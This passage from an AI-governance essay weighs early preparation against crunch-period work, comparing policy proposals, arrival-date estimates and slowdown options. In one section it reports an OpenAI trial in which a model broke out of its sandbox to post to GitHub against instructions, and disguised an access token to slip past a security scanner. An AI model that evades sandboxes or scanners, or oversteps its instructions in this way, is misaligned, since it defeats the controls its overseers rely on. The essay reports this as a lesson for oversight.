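Failing to notice a problem and noticing it but failing to act can also be hard to tell apart. Max Bazerman, a Harvard Business School professor who studies why leaders miss things, gave an example from his own experience in *Seeing what leaders miss* (Harvard Gazette, 2014). He was an expert witness for the US government in a lawsuit against the tobacco industry, and just before he was due to testify, he felt pressure from the government to weaken his written testimony. This vaguely bothered him, but he was busy and did nothing. Six weeks later he read that another expert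 in the case had felt the same pressure, and only then realised that he might have seen witness tampering. Asked whether he had failed to notice or had noticed and failed to act, he said the answer was often "somewhere in the middle".

This is mildly encouraging for outsiders. Bazerman already knew the most important facts, and seeing someone else take the same thing seriously changed his mind. So pointing something out may sometimes persuade people who already half know it.

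### How much companies miss

Zajac and Bazerman (1991) argued in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* that business decision-makers typically have blind spots about their competitors' decisions. They thought this might explain why industries build more capacity than they can use, why new ventures fail, and why companies pay so far above the market price to take over others. For example, a manufacturer that builds a factory because demand is rising may forget that its rivals can see the same demand and are building factories too. Similarly, an AI company that skips a month of testing to get ahead could forget that its rival may do the same. Both would then have done less testing without gaining any ground.

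*Perceiving Competitive Reactions* (Clark and Montgomery, 1996) measured how often people notice what their competitors are doing. In the study, 61 business students and 100 executives played a marketing simulation in 35 teams. In each round from the third on, the teams wrote down whether they were reacting to a competitor and whether they thought any competitor had reacted to them. The researchers compared these answers to check whether the teams were right about their competitors' reactions.

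| | Team noticed a reaction | Team noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor said it had reacted | 26 | 97 |
| Competitor had not reacted | 49 | 338 |

The teams noticed only 26 of 123 reactions, or 21%, and about two-thirds of the reactions they thought they saw hadn't happened. They were right in 71% of all cases, but a team that always answered "no reaction" would have been right 76% of the time. Teams that missed more reactions performed worse. Late in the game, the teams that perceived the most reactions did best, even if they were wrong about them. Clark and Montgomery suggest that some paranoia may be good for a company, though successful teams may simply have had more reason to think others were watching them.

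Real managers don't seem to think much about competitors' reactions either. For *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003), business students who didn't know the study's purpose interviewed managers about a recent decision. Of the 57 managers who discussed a pricing decision, only 5% recalled considering how competitors might react. When asked what they would consider if they were making a similar decision today, 18% mentioned it. These percentages represent only about three and ten people, but several managers said they regretted not having thought about competitors' reactions at the time, so a simple question may have been enough to make them do so.

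But some of this was deliberate. When Montgomery and colleagues showed their findings to other experienced managers, the main explanation was that predicting competitors' reactions isn't worth the trouble, since the information is hard to get and the predictions are unreliable. A reminder won't change the mind of a manager who has decided this, but an outsider might still help by predicting the reactions and telling the manager.

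Some companies understand their competitors well. *Managerial Models of Competitive Dynamics* (Reger and Mahoney, 1993) discusses General Electric and Westinghouse, the main American makers of large electrical turbines. Both companies apparently saw that if one greatly expanded its factories, the other would do the same and the industry would have too much capacity, so neither tried it. But these two companies had watched each other for years. Frontier AI developers have more competitors and less time to learn how each one behaves.

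All these studies are about other industries and missing what a competitor does. None measured how often a company misses a useful option of its own, which the argument for affordances depends on. They make it easier to believe that capable, well-paid people overlook important things, but they don't show how many good ideas an outsider could find.

### Predictable surprises

Bazerman and Michael Watkins studied larger failures in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. A predictable surprise catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had the information they needed to foresee it. One of their examples is the attacks of September 11, 2001. As Bazerman explains in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), the US government knew that hijackers had tried to crash an airliner into the Eiffel Tower in 1994. It also knew that airport screening was lax and that the screeners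 were poorly trained and poorly paid. Nobody knew the date or the targets, but Bazerman argues that the government knew enough to fix the weaknesses. He estimates that sealing the cockpit door of every airliner would have cost about $1 billion.

Bazerman and Watkins found psychological, organisational and political causes. The table below gives Bazerman's examples, mostly from climate change. The last column, on what an outsider could do, is this report's inference.

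| Cause | Example | What an outsider's suggestion might do |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimism | Expecting new technology to solve the problem | Help, if it comes with good evidence |
| Self-serving ideas of fairness | Rich and emerging countries blame each other | Help a little, if both sides trust the outsider |
| Too little weight on the future | A university saves on construction and pays more for energy ever after | Help, if it shows a quick payoff |
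| Preferring harm from inaction to harm from action | Many people refuse a vaccine that would kill fewer children than the disease | Help a little, by making the cost of doing nothing clear |
| Ignoring what isn't vivid | Losing a car feels more real than a distant flood | Help, if it includes a demonstration |
| Nobody in charge | Several US agencies each had some of the information about the hijackers | Help only if someone takes on the job |
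| Special interests | Oil and car companies lobby against climate laws | Almost nothing |

Bazerman warns against picking a single cause, because fixing one leaves the others in place. An organisation may therefore still do nothing after an outsider supplies a missing fact.

This research is often a better argument for other kinds of work than for pointing out overlooked threats. Bazerman and Watkins say that avoiding a surprise requires recognising the threat, making it a priority and mobilising people to deal with it. On climate change, Bazerman doubts that recognition was the US government's main problem and puts more blame on short-term priorities and lobbying. On airline security, he thinks the Clinton administration recognised the threat but didn't make it a priority, while the Bush administration later failed to recognise it. So only one of these three failures was mainly a failure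 to recognise the threat.

Bazerman's cases also have a hindsight problem. After a disaster, investigators can find the warnings that turned out to be right, but leaders had received many others about things that never happened. The cases show that organisations ignored some good warnings, but not how a busy leader should have told them from the rest. An outsider reporting a new AI risk will have to compete with other warnings for such a leader's attention.

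### How to look for a blind spot

One way to start is to list what an actor can do, or its "affordances". Stein-Perlman had seen no such lists, and wrote one for governments and one for AI companies. The first includes regulating, funding research, sharing information and signing treaties. The second includes merging with a competitor, opening up to an outside auditor, and committing to share profits or to stop and help a rival. Stein-Perlman also suggests looking for affordances that individual machine-learning researchers could use alone or together. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on the Institute for Law & AI's website, treats mapping affordances as an area of research, and includes universities and computing hardware suppliers among the actors.

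The lists mostly contain things people already know about, and as Stein-Perlman points out, a really new option can't already be part of what an actor does. The lists are more useful as headings under which to look for something new. In an April 2023 post about slowing AI, Stein-Perlman asked what important actions actors could take, but admitted to not having thought much about it yet and described the post as underdeveloped. Finding good affordances may be harder than the argument suggests.

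Another method is to imagine a failure and work backwards. This is a form of what Stein-Perlman calls threat modelling, which means understanding how a disaster would happen well enough to see where someone could have stopped it. A group can also imagine a future that went well and ask what had to be true for it to happen.

A third possibility is to look at what similar organisations have done. This follows from Grace's comment, since an option that one company has never considered may be routine for another. The outsider can also argue for the idea more persuasively by pointing to someone who has tried it.

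Finally, an organisation can let outsiders look for what it overlooks. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette that leaders should often ask people inside and outside the organisation which critical threats they are ignoring. Suppliers and customers may be good people to ask. *Competitive blind spots in an institutional field* (Ng, Westgren and Sonka, 2009) argues that overconfidence gives managers a self-centred view of competition, so they don't realise that others in the chain from supplier to customer see it differently.

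The company with the disappearing records shows how these methods could work together. Suppose a small governance group doesn't yet know about the records and starts by listing what an AI company can do. Under "improve security" it writes down protecting the model's weights, checking new staff and monitoring what in-house models do. These are all familiar, and the company says it does them.

The group then imagines that an in-house model has been putting faults into the company's code for ten weeks before anyone notices. The engineers would need a record of every change the model made, the instructions it had at the time, and a saved copy of the model to test. The group asks how each of these might be missing. It also looks at other industries and notes that airliners carry flight recorders and banks keep transaction records for years, so investigators can work out what went wrong long afterwards.

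The group then asks an engineer at the company how long the records last. The engineer says thirty days and thinks someone copied the setting from the web servers. A member of the safety team is surprised by the limit. So the company probably didn't know about it, though the group should check with the lawyers before assuming that nobody wanted the records gone.

If the models produce 10 terabytes of records a day, keeping them for a year instead of thirty days means storing another 335 days' worth, or 3,350 terabytes. At $4 per terabyte per month, that would cost $13,400 a month, very little for a company that spends billions on computing. The records would also help engineers find ordinary bugs, so the company has its own reason to keep them.

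The group sends a one-page proposal to the head of infrastructure, who can change the setting. The group asks the company to keep the records for a year in storage that the models can't alter, and to name one person who must approve any earlier deletion. It also suggests limiting who can read the records, because they contain staff conversations and could be useful to a thief. Most of the work went into finding the right question, and the group could easily have spent the same weeks on one with a reassuring answer.

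### When pointing things out doesn't help

The people who most need advice may not know what advice they need. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's draft, the forecaster Eli Lifland recommended choosing one person whose actions the research should inform. This makes the goal more concrete, and the researcher can ask that person whether the work was useful. Stein-Perlman agreed for someone who makes the best possible use of their information, but feared that most people don't, and that most will also be wrong about which subjects they should know more about.

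Lifland's test is good for checking whether a proposal is clear and practical, but less good for finding blind spots, since people can't ask for help with a problem they haven't noticed. An executive might ask for a forecast of a competitor's next model, for example, when the missing records are a much bigger problem. The group may have to give busy people advice they didn't request, and then keep pushing until they act on it. This takes more effort than sending an email, but less than campaigning against their interests.

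A more serious worry is that pointing out an option may lead someone to do something harmful. Stein-Perlman's list of what governments can do includes taking over companies, attacking companies abroad, and running research projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The same post gives "we need a Manhattan Project for AI" as an example of a possibly harmful idea that researchers might want to stop from spreading. Stein-Perlman was not recommending everything on the list, but an official who reads it still learns about these options.

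This problem is worse if Grace is right that people copy actions they have seen, because they may copy bad ones as readily as good ones, and nobody can make them forget. The danger is small with the disappearing records, where the worst result is probably that someone reads records they shouldn't. It would be much greater if the group told a government that it could seize a company's best model before release. Before suggesting something like that, the group should ask what the least careful government would do with the idea and whether a private conversation would be safer than a public list, and it may be best not to mention some options at all.

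Advisers overlook things too. Gresham College's lecture *Predictable Surprises* describes a Nimrod aircraft that caught fire because of a design flaw dating from 1969. The aircraft had passed a formal safety examination less than two years before the fire. Inspectors can miss the same thing as everyone else, and their approval may then make people less likely to look again. Advisers can also misunderstand the organisation they advise. Reger and Mahoney note that the turbine makers' managers may have seen their situation quite differently from the researchers who later analysed it.

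Bazerman recommends changing advisers regularly, because he thinks many organisations keep hiring the same consultants until the consultants become insiders and lose the fresh view they were hired for. But Stein-Perlman thinks finding great affordances takes a deep understanding of how an actor thinks and what its incentives are, as well as a good view of it from outside. A new adviser won't have that understanding, and after five years of working with a company may have stopped noticing what is odd about it.

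A governance group could get some of both by pairing a person who knows the company well with one who has never worked with it. In the example, the newcomer might ask why the records disappear after thirty days, and the other person would know which engineer to call and whether the lawyers were likely to object. That contact is hard to make in the week before a deployment, when the engineer is busy and has little reason to trust a stranger.

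## The case for preparing well before the crunch

People who favour early preparation think that nearly everything that matters in a crunch period, including knowing which engineer to call, can't be arranged in the last week. Suppose a company tells a government on Monday that on Friday it will deploy a model that might be able to sabotage its developer's research. To respond sensibly, a minister needs staff who can test the model, a legal right to see the company's own results, and a law that allows a month's delay instead of a total ban. Governments take years to hire such staff and pass such laws. If nobody has started, the minister can only do nothing or do something drastic, and even an excellent adviser can't create a better option by Friday. On this view, people can make the most difference in the years beforehand, when they can still change which options the minister will have.

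### Building assets for decisions nobody can foresee

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing a research centre in the field, describes research as a way to build assets for decisions that chief executives, generals, diplomats, AI researchers and heads of state will make later. These assets include technical solutions, strategic advice, a shared understanding of the risks, and competent advisers with the credibility and contacts to get a hearing.

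Many funders judge research by the value of its written answers, an approach Dafoe calls the product model. It suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the product should be. But he guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from other things, such as what researchers learn along the way and the junior people they train and place in jobs. The figure is only a guess, and Dafoe's own centre produced assets of this kind. He adds that a centre may still do best by aiming for good research, much as governments award science grants on merit but also want the trained people the grants produce.

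Dafoe values people above documents because he expects documents to go out of date. He predicts any plan for international control of AI drafted many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", since so much depends on which governments are strong, what the risks turn out to be and how people see them. Trying to write the plan is still worthwhile, because those who try will be able to write a better one faster once they know the details.

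Dafoe's example is the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined atomic weapons in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of global control. When governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things Wells could not have known, including Soviet spying, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the rules of the new United Nations. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts in many fields who can adapt their knowledge to the problem and whom people in power already trust.

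The story also supports focusing on crunch periods. Wells was broadly right three decades early, but international control still failed, and a few people did great damage to the plan in about a year. Someone with influence over Baruch might have achieved more than someone writing far-sighted essays. But that person would have needed to know Baruch and understand the physics before 1946.

Dafoe also doubts that the moment just before a deployment is always the best time to reduce risk. He points out that policies that reduce smoking can prevent more cancer deaths than investment in chemotherapy. Similarly, keeping governments competent and talking to each other might do more for AI safety than advising a company just before a launch.

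### What to do early and what to leave

Although early work is valuable, a group shouldn't do everything as soon as possible. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

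Ord gives four reasons why it is often better to do some work early. Changing direction helps more before people have gone far in the wrong one. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, helps for longer if it comes first. Growth, such as recruiting people who then recruit others, needs time to compound. And some jobs have what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that one stage can't begin until the previous one is complete, as with the storeys of a skyscraper.

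So Ord would put direction-setting, training and growth early, and leave most work on specific risks until later. He finds it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on choosing a better direction was worth ten times as much. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject academically respectable enough to attract others.

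When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. The advice changes if that date is much closer. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour's worth of recruits becomes about 95 hours' worth after 25 years (1.2<sup>25</sup> ≈ 95), which is close to the hundredfold return Ord thought possible. After three years it is only 1.7 hours' worth. Nearsightedness also matters less over three years, since people can already see which companies and what kind of systems they are dealing with. By Ord's reasoning, a group that expects powerful AI soon has less reason to recruit students and more reason to work on specific problems.

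Serial depth, by contrast, becomes more pressing as the wait gets shorter. Ord was least sure of this reason, and the business examples he knew of needed a couple of years at most, but government may be slower. A legislature has to pass a law before anyone can fund the agency it creates, and the agency has to hire people before they can write its rules. Extra money at the end won't let these steps happen at the same time.

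### Light rules and a well-prepared government

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, propose how governments should act on this concern. They start from four assumptions: transformative AI could arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it; its military uses mean it will need some government oversight; and governments need years to build the institutions that could provide that oversight. They conclude that governments should regulate lightly for now, while spending heavily on the ability to learn what is happening and respond well.

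They oppose detailed rules now because lawmakers are bad at predicting technology. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind it. Legislators would have needed another bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency with the power to define "frontier model" could have changed it much faster.

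The measures they do want are mostly about information and people. Companies would report test results and security precautions to a national agency, and auditors would check whether the companies follow their own safety policies. Employees who told the government about a serious danger would have protection even if their company had broken no law. Governments would pay enough to hire AI experts, and might keep a "reserve corps" of outside specialists for emergencies. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be tiny. One reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

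The "radical" part is how much they would spend. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of improving a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would easily justify the money. This is reasonable for a rich government deciding whether to fund one more testing team. It's less helpful for a small group, or for a senator with time to push one bill, who has to choose between measures. Almost any measure would look good compared with doing nothing, but another one might have a 20% chance of working instead of 5%.

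A more awkward problem is that, under Winter and Bullock's proposals, officials could know exactly what is wrong with a model and still have no clear authority to delay it. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against its critics or to entrench itself. They cite the US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic as an example of such abuse, but admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. Legislators would then have to grant the authority to delay a model, perhaps in a hurry, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in all of 2023.

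### Drafts, triggers and powers for a crisis

The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that Congress often passes sweeping laws within days or weeks of a crisis, and that their content comes almost entirely from proposals and relationships that already exist. In the 2008 financial crisis, the $700 billion bank rescue grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. A US commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in 2020, and a 2022 law on reporting such attacks drew heavily on those recommendations.

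From this, gabsherm concludes that people worried about AI should have short proposals ready and should spend years getting to know the staff who draft laws. The cases all ended in new laws, so we can't tell from them how many well-prepared proposals failed. The cases also came from inside government, as gabsherm points out, so they are weaker evidence about what a think tank could do. And the PATRIOT Act shows that the proposal already available isn't necessarily a good one. If anything, that strengthens the case for preparing, since more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI and some of them will have their own drafts.

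Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to international agreements in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules for frontier AI nearly impossible at present. A crisis might change that, so they want governments to draft treaties now and agree in advance on "red lines", meaning risks that none of them will accept. The treaties should come in separate parts that negotiators can combine to suit the crisis. One precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough countries were willing to agree.

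They also want each government to have contingency powers that take effect automatically when a trigger it defined in advance occurs. Officials could then quickly demand data from a company, temporarily restrict what it does with its systems, and open emergency channels to other governments. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers. With an automatic trigger, the government doesn't have to argue about whether the situation is serious enough while it gets worse. But the government has to define the trigger before it knows what the crisis will be, which brings back Ord's problem of nearsightedness. If the trigger is the theft of a model's weights, the powers won't take effect when a company's own staff misuse the model.

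Wilkinson and colleagues compare three past crises to see when preparation helps. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and set tougher rules for banks. The crisis had hurt all the major economies, experts broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and central banks and other institutions were already in place to take charge. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, strengthened national cybersecurity agencies that people already trusted. COVID-19 was a much bigger shock, but it left few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic. The World Health Organization was weak, and governments blamed each other and disagreed about where the virus came from.

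Three cases can't establish a rule, but the comparison is a useful warning. An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis, especially if one company's model caused it and the company's home government denied responsibility. In that case, a finished treaty would not be enough. Investigators whom both sides trusted would probably help more, and trust takes a long time to build. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best because they would prefer governments to agree before anyone gets hurt.

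### Arrival dates and the value of more time

If preparation is slow, it seems natural to want powerful AI to arrive later, leaving more time to prepare. Forethought's comparison of arrival dates partly supports this. Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, estimated how likely a very good future would be, assuming no AI takeover, for different dates at which AI research became fully automated. Each researcher multiplied four probabilities, all of which assumed that the dangers listed before them had not happened.

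| Chance of avoiding | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Other catastrophes, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| A world in which too few people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Bad reflection on values, or failed bargains between people who hold different ones | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
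| **Product** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The 30 to 50% comes from dividing each 2035 product by the matching 2027 one, which gives about 1.29 for Mia and 1.54 for Will. To do as much good as cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case, someone would need to cut it in the 2027 case by about 1.3 points on Mia's figures or 1.5 on Will's.

The comparison also depends on how likely each case is. If the 2027 case is twice as likely as the 2035 case, 0.75 points in 2027 would be enough to match 1 point in 2035. The estimate is less certain than the ratio suggests, because Mia and Will differ almost fivefold on how good the future would be, and most of the gap between the two dates comes from the last two rows, where both have little to go on. The estimate also doesn't favour waiting as long as possible, since both think the future would be worth less if automation came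 in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then.

Forethought steers experienced researchers towards the 2027 case because, if AI research is fully automated by the end of that year, skilled people will be scarcer than money and new organisations won't have time to hire and train them. It steers funders towards the 2035 case because a later date lets them increase spending gradually. A later date also makes a long period with controllable, human-level AI workers more likely, and funders could run as many copies of those workers as they could afford.

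Work on dangers other than AI takeover, such as coups, achieves little if AI takes over anyway. Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if automation comes later, so it tentatively suggests that people doing this work focus on dates around 2045.

All of this compares different arrival dates for full automation. If full automation comes in 2035, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point protects the same future whether a group does the work in 2027 or in 2034, so the 30 to 50% applies equally to both. The estimate therefore gives no direct reason to favor early preparation over work in a crunch period, or the reverse.

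The reasoning about people and money carries over, though Forethought doesn't make this argument itself. Whenever a critical deployment comes, funders have to spend money on training people years before it, but they can wait to spend on AI workers until some are worth hiring. Experienced researchers can change direction quickly, so they have less need to commit early. The 2027 case now leaves only about a year, so anyone planning for it has almost no time to prepare before the crunch.

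### Leaving work for later AI

Some AI strategy researchers think there is good reason to postpone a lot of preparation, because AI will probably become very good at this kind of research, perhaps within five years. If a question will get a hundred times as much effort before anyone needs the answer, a paper written on it today will hardly matter. On this view, people should first work on questions that can't wait, such as how AI will affect government in the next few years and which early choices will be hard to reverse, and leave the exact legal arrangements for living alongside superintelligence until later.

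The size of this effect depends on how likely AI help is to arrive in time. Suppose research has logarithmic returns, so one more paper is worth a hundredth as much when there is a hundred times as much existing work. If AI has a probability *q* of expanding the work that much in time, the expected value of a paper today is (1−*q*) + *q*/100 of its value without AI help. That is about half when *q* is 50% and about a ninth when it is 90%. So the prospect of AI help is a good reason to prefer urgent questions, but an important question may still be worth some work even if AI will probably answer it later.

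AI's help might not come in time, for several reasons. AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at strategy. Companies may keep the best systems to themselves, so that a small governance group can't use them. Officials may also need months to get used to an idea, so an answer that arrives during the crunch could be too late.

The argument applies best to written answers, which Dafoe thought were the smaller part of the value. AI could draft a treaty in an afternoon, but two governments that distrust each other would still have to agree to inspections. It could write an excellent briefing, but a minister who has never heard of the group sending it might ignore it. So the prospect of better AI is mainly a reason to spend less of the year on papers and more on laws, institutions and relationships.

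### How much preparation a slowdown needs

Another objection is that governments could act with little warning. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes four ways the US government could "pace" frontier AI, meaning hold back the date at which companies reach a given level of capability. The group thinks the government could already require this with "essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make it work better and cost less.

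| Option | Example of the rule | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve outside customers | Possibly just heavy penalties and protected whistleblowers |
| Fixed shares of computing | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish | Auditors inside the companies |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who can tell when a model is doing AI research |
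| Limit on risk | No company may create more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | Several competent risk assessors whose judgement the government respects |

The AI Futures Project considers the last option ideal because a company could keep advancing whenever it had good evidence that doing so was safe. This option is also the hardest to prepare for and the easiest for a hostile government to abuse. The pause needs hardly any preparation because it is crude, and the project sees it as a stopgap.

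Even the pause may need more preparation than this suggests. American agencies have only the powers that the law gives them, and no federal law mentions how a company should divide its computing. Officials would have to interpret an older law broadly, such as the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to make factories produce more, and a court might stop them. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its options may need approval from Congress. But the US government forced AI models off the market in 2026 without a new law, so a determined president might not wait for one.

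In August 2026 the think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) took a more cautious line and proposed 23 preparatory measures. IFP isn't sure that slowing down would be worthwhile, so it proposes a conditional rule. The government would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The preparations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it. IFP tried to choose measures that would cost little or prove useful even if the danger never came. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposals, warns that without preparation now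 this strategy "will be impossible to implement".

The two groups seem to disagree completely because they have different policies in mind. A government can order a crude pause almost overnight, but it can't distinguish dangerous research from harmless research without thresholds, tests and inspectors. Preparation would mostly make a pause more precise, though it may also allow a longer one. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so a longer slowdown would need an international agreement and slow work on verification.

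### Preparing for thirteen days

The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* argues for preparing early because the decisive moment will probably resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days and which President Kennedy handled with about fifteen advisers. A president who suddenly became alarmed about superintelligence would have to make a deal with China using whatever spies, satellites, inspectors and export records were already available. There would be no time for an elaborate treaty, so the post proposes starting with a rough interim deal and improving it later.

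By the author's count, fewer than a hundred people work full-time on how to verify what others are doing with frontier AI, and there could be a hundred to a thousand times as many once governments take the problem seriously. Work on advanced cryptographic methods can wait for the extra people, but simple inspection procedures, a realistic account of what each country would accept, and advisers who understand arms control have to be ready beforehand.

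Much of the disagreement between preparing early and focusing on the crunch disappears here. GovAI, the centre that Dafoe directed, made a similar point in its review of 2020, which described much AI governance work as "preparation for a constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last. The Treasury's three pages would have been worth little if no crisis had come, but they saved Congress from having to start from scratch during one. A small group with a year to prepare could likewise choose a decision it expects a few people to face in a hurry, write a short proposal for it, and get to know the person who would need it. The group might choose the wrong decision, but some preparations, such as legal protection for whistleblowers, don't depend on guessing correctly because they also help in ordinary years.

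## The case that no few deployments are decisive

A short proposal written for a hurried decision is useful only if such a decision comes, and many people who study AI doubt that it will. Some expect companies to release AI in steps small enough to learn from. Others think AI can change the world only as fast as hospitals, courts and offices adopt it. Still others fear that people could lose control of their societies without any single release causing it. These groups disagree about much else. For instance, if people can lose control gradually, the small releases that the first group expects are not reassuring.

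### Learning from each release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do mental work at least as well as a person) as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Its early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* instead calls the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

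If AI advances in one big jump, a company can only rehearse for it, and the sensible way to do that is to treat today's weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it held back at first for fear of misuse. If progress is steady, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from people using the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and argues that it also gives society time to adapt. A governance group that agreed would spread its year's work over many releases, perhaps by collecting reports of what went wrong, instead of saving its effort for one.

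Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that the statement shifted the burden of proof, tipping the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi warned of "phase changes" between models, when old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He added that anyone who waits for visible harm before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. Gradual deployment is safe only if minor harms appear well before catastrophic ones.

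OpenAI makes some concessions to this worry in its statement. It accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that if a model becomes too risky, the company may limit access to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. In the second case, the public would never use the model, and the important decisions would all be about internal deployment.

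OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a real trial of the idea, in which a limited group inside the company used a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's rules asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and posted the results to GitHub. In another task, it tried to fetch other systems' private solutions, and a security scanner blocked it after spotting an access token, a digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when its program ran.

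OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run, not just individual actions, and can stop the run. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

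That seems fair, but the episode is about equally good evidence for paying special attention to first deployments. OpenAI learned its lessons from a small, monitored internal trial. The problem also appeared with the first use of a new kind of model. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so watching them more closely would not have revealed it, which is roughly what Zvi meant by a phase change. OpenAI also couldn't fully undo the leak. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but others in the competition had already seen the model's method, and several later record-breaking entries cite it. That was harmless because the method was only a good training trick.

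### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that release dates matter much. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in this sense can still be important. Electricity changed nearly everything, but it did so over decades, as factories and households worked out what to do with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and the adoption of those products, which each move at their own pace. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product built on them, and people making simple apps for themselves as early adoption. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it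 can happen. They are blunter in the subtitle of another essay, from May 2025: "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, a hospital's decision to let AI prescribe drugs matters more than the release of the model behind it, and there will be thousands of such decisions. The essay recommends that governments try to reduce uncertainty and rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. The small group might then work on who is liable when an AI system misreads a scan, or on how a power company keeps running after an attack. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

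Narayanan and Kapoor still hold this thesis. In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and they are expanding the essay into a book. In the guide, they find it strange that many readers came to agree with them after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed, since a single product should not change anyone's mind about the course of AI. By the same standard, an impressive model in 2026 shouldn't change anyone's mind either. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test in the time a governance group has.

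Some of the 2026 evidence fits their view. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* how the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would and one attempt per task. None reliably met Epoch's standards, and they did worst on tasks that needed broad judgement. Yet in six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat a difficult video game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic setting. Models can evidently improve very fast at some tasks without becoming reliable at work like Epoch's.

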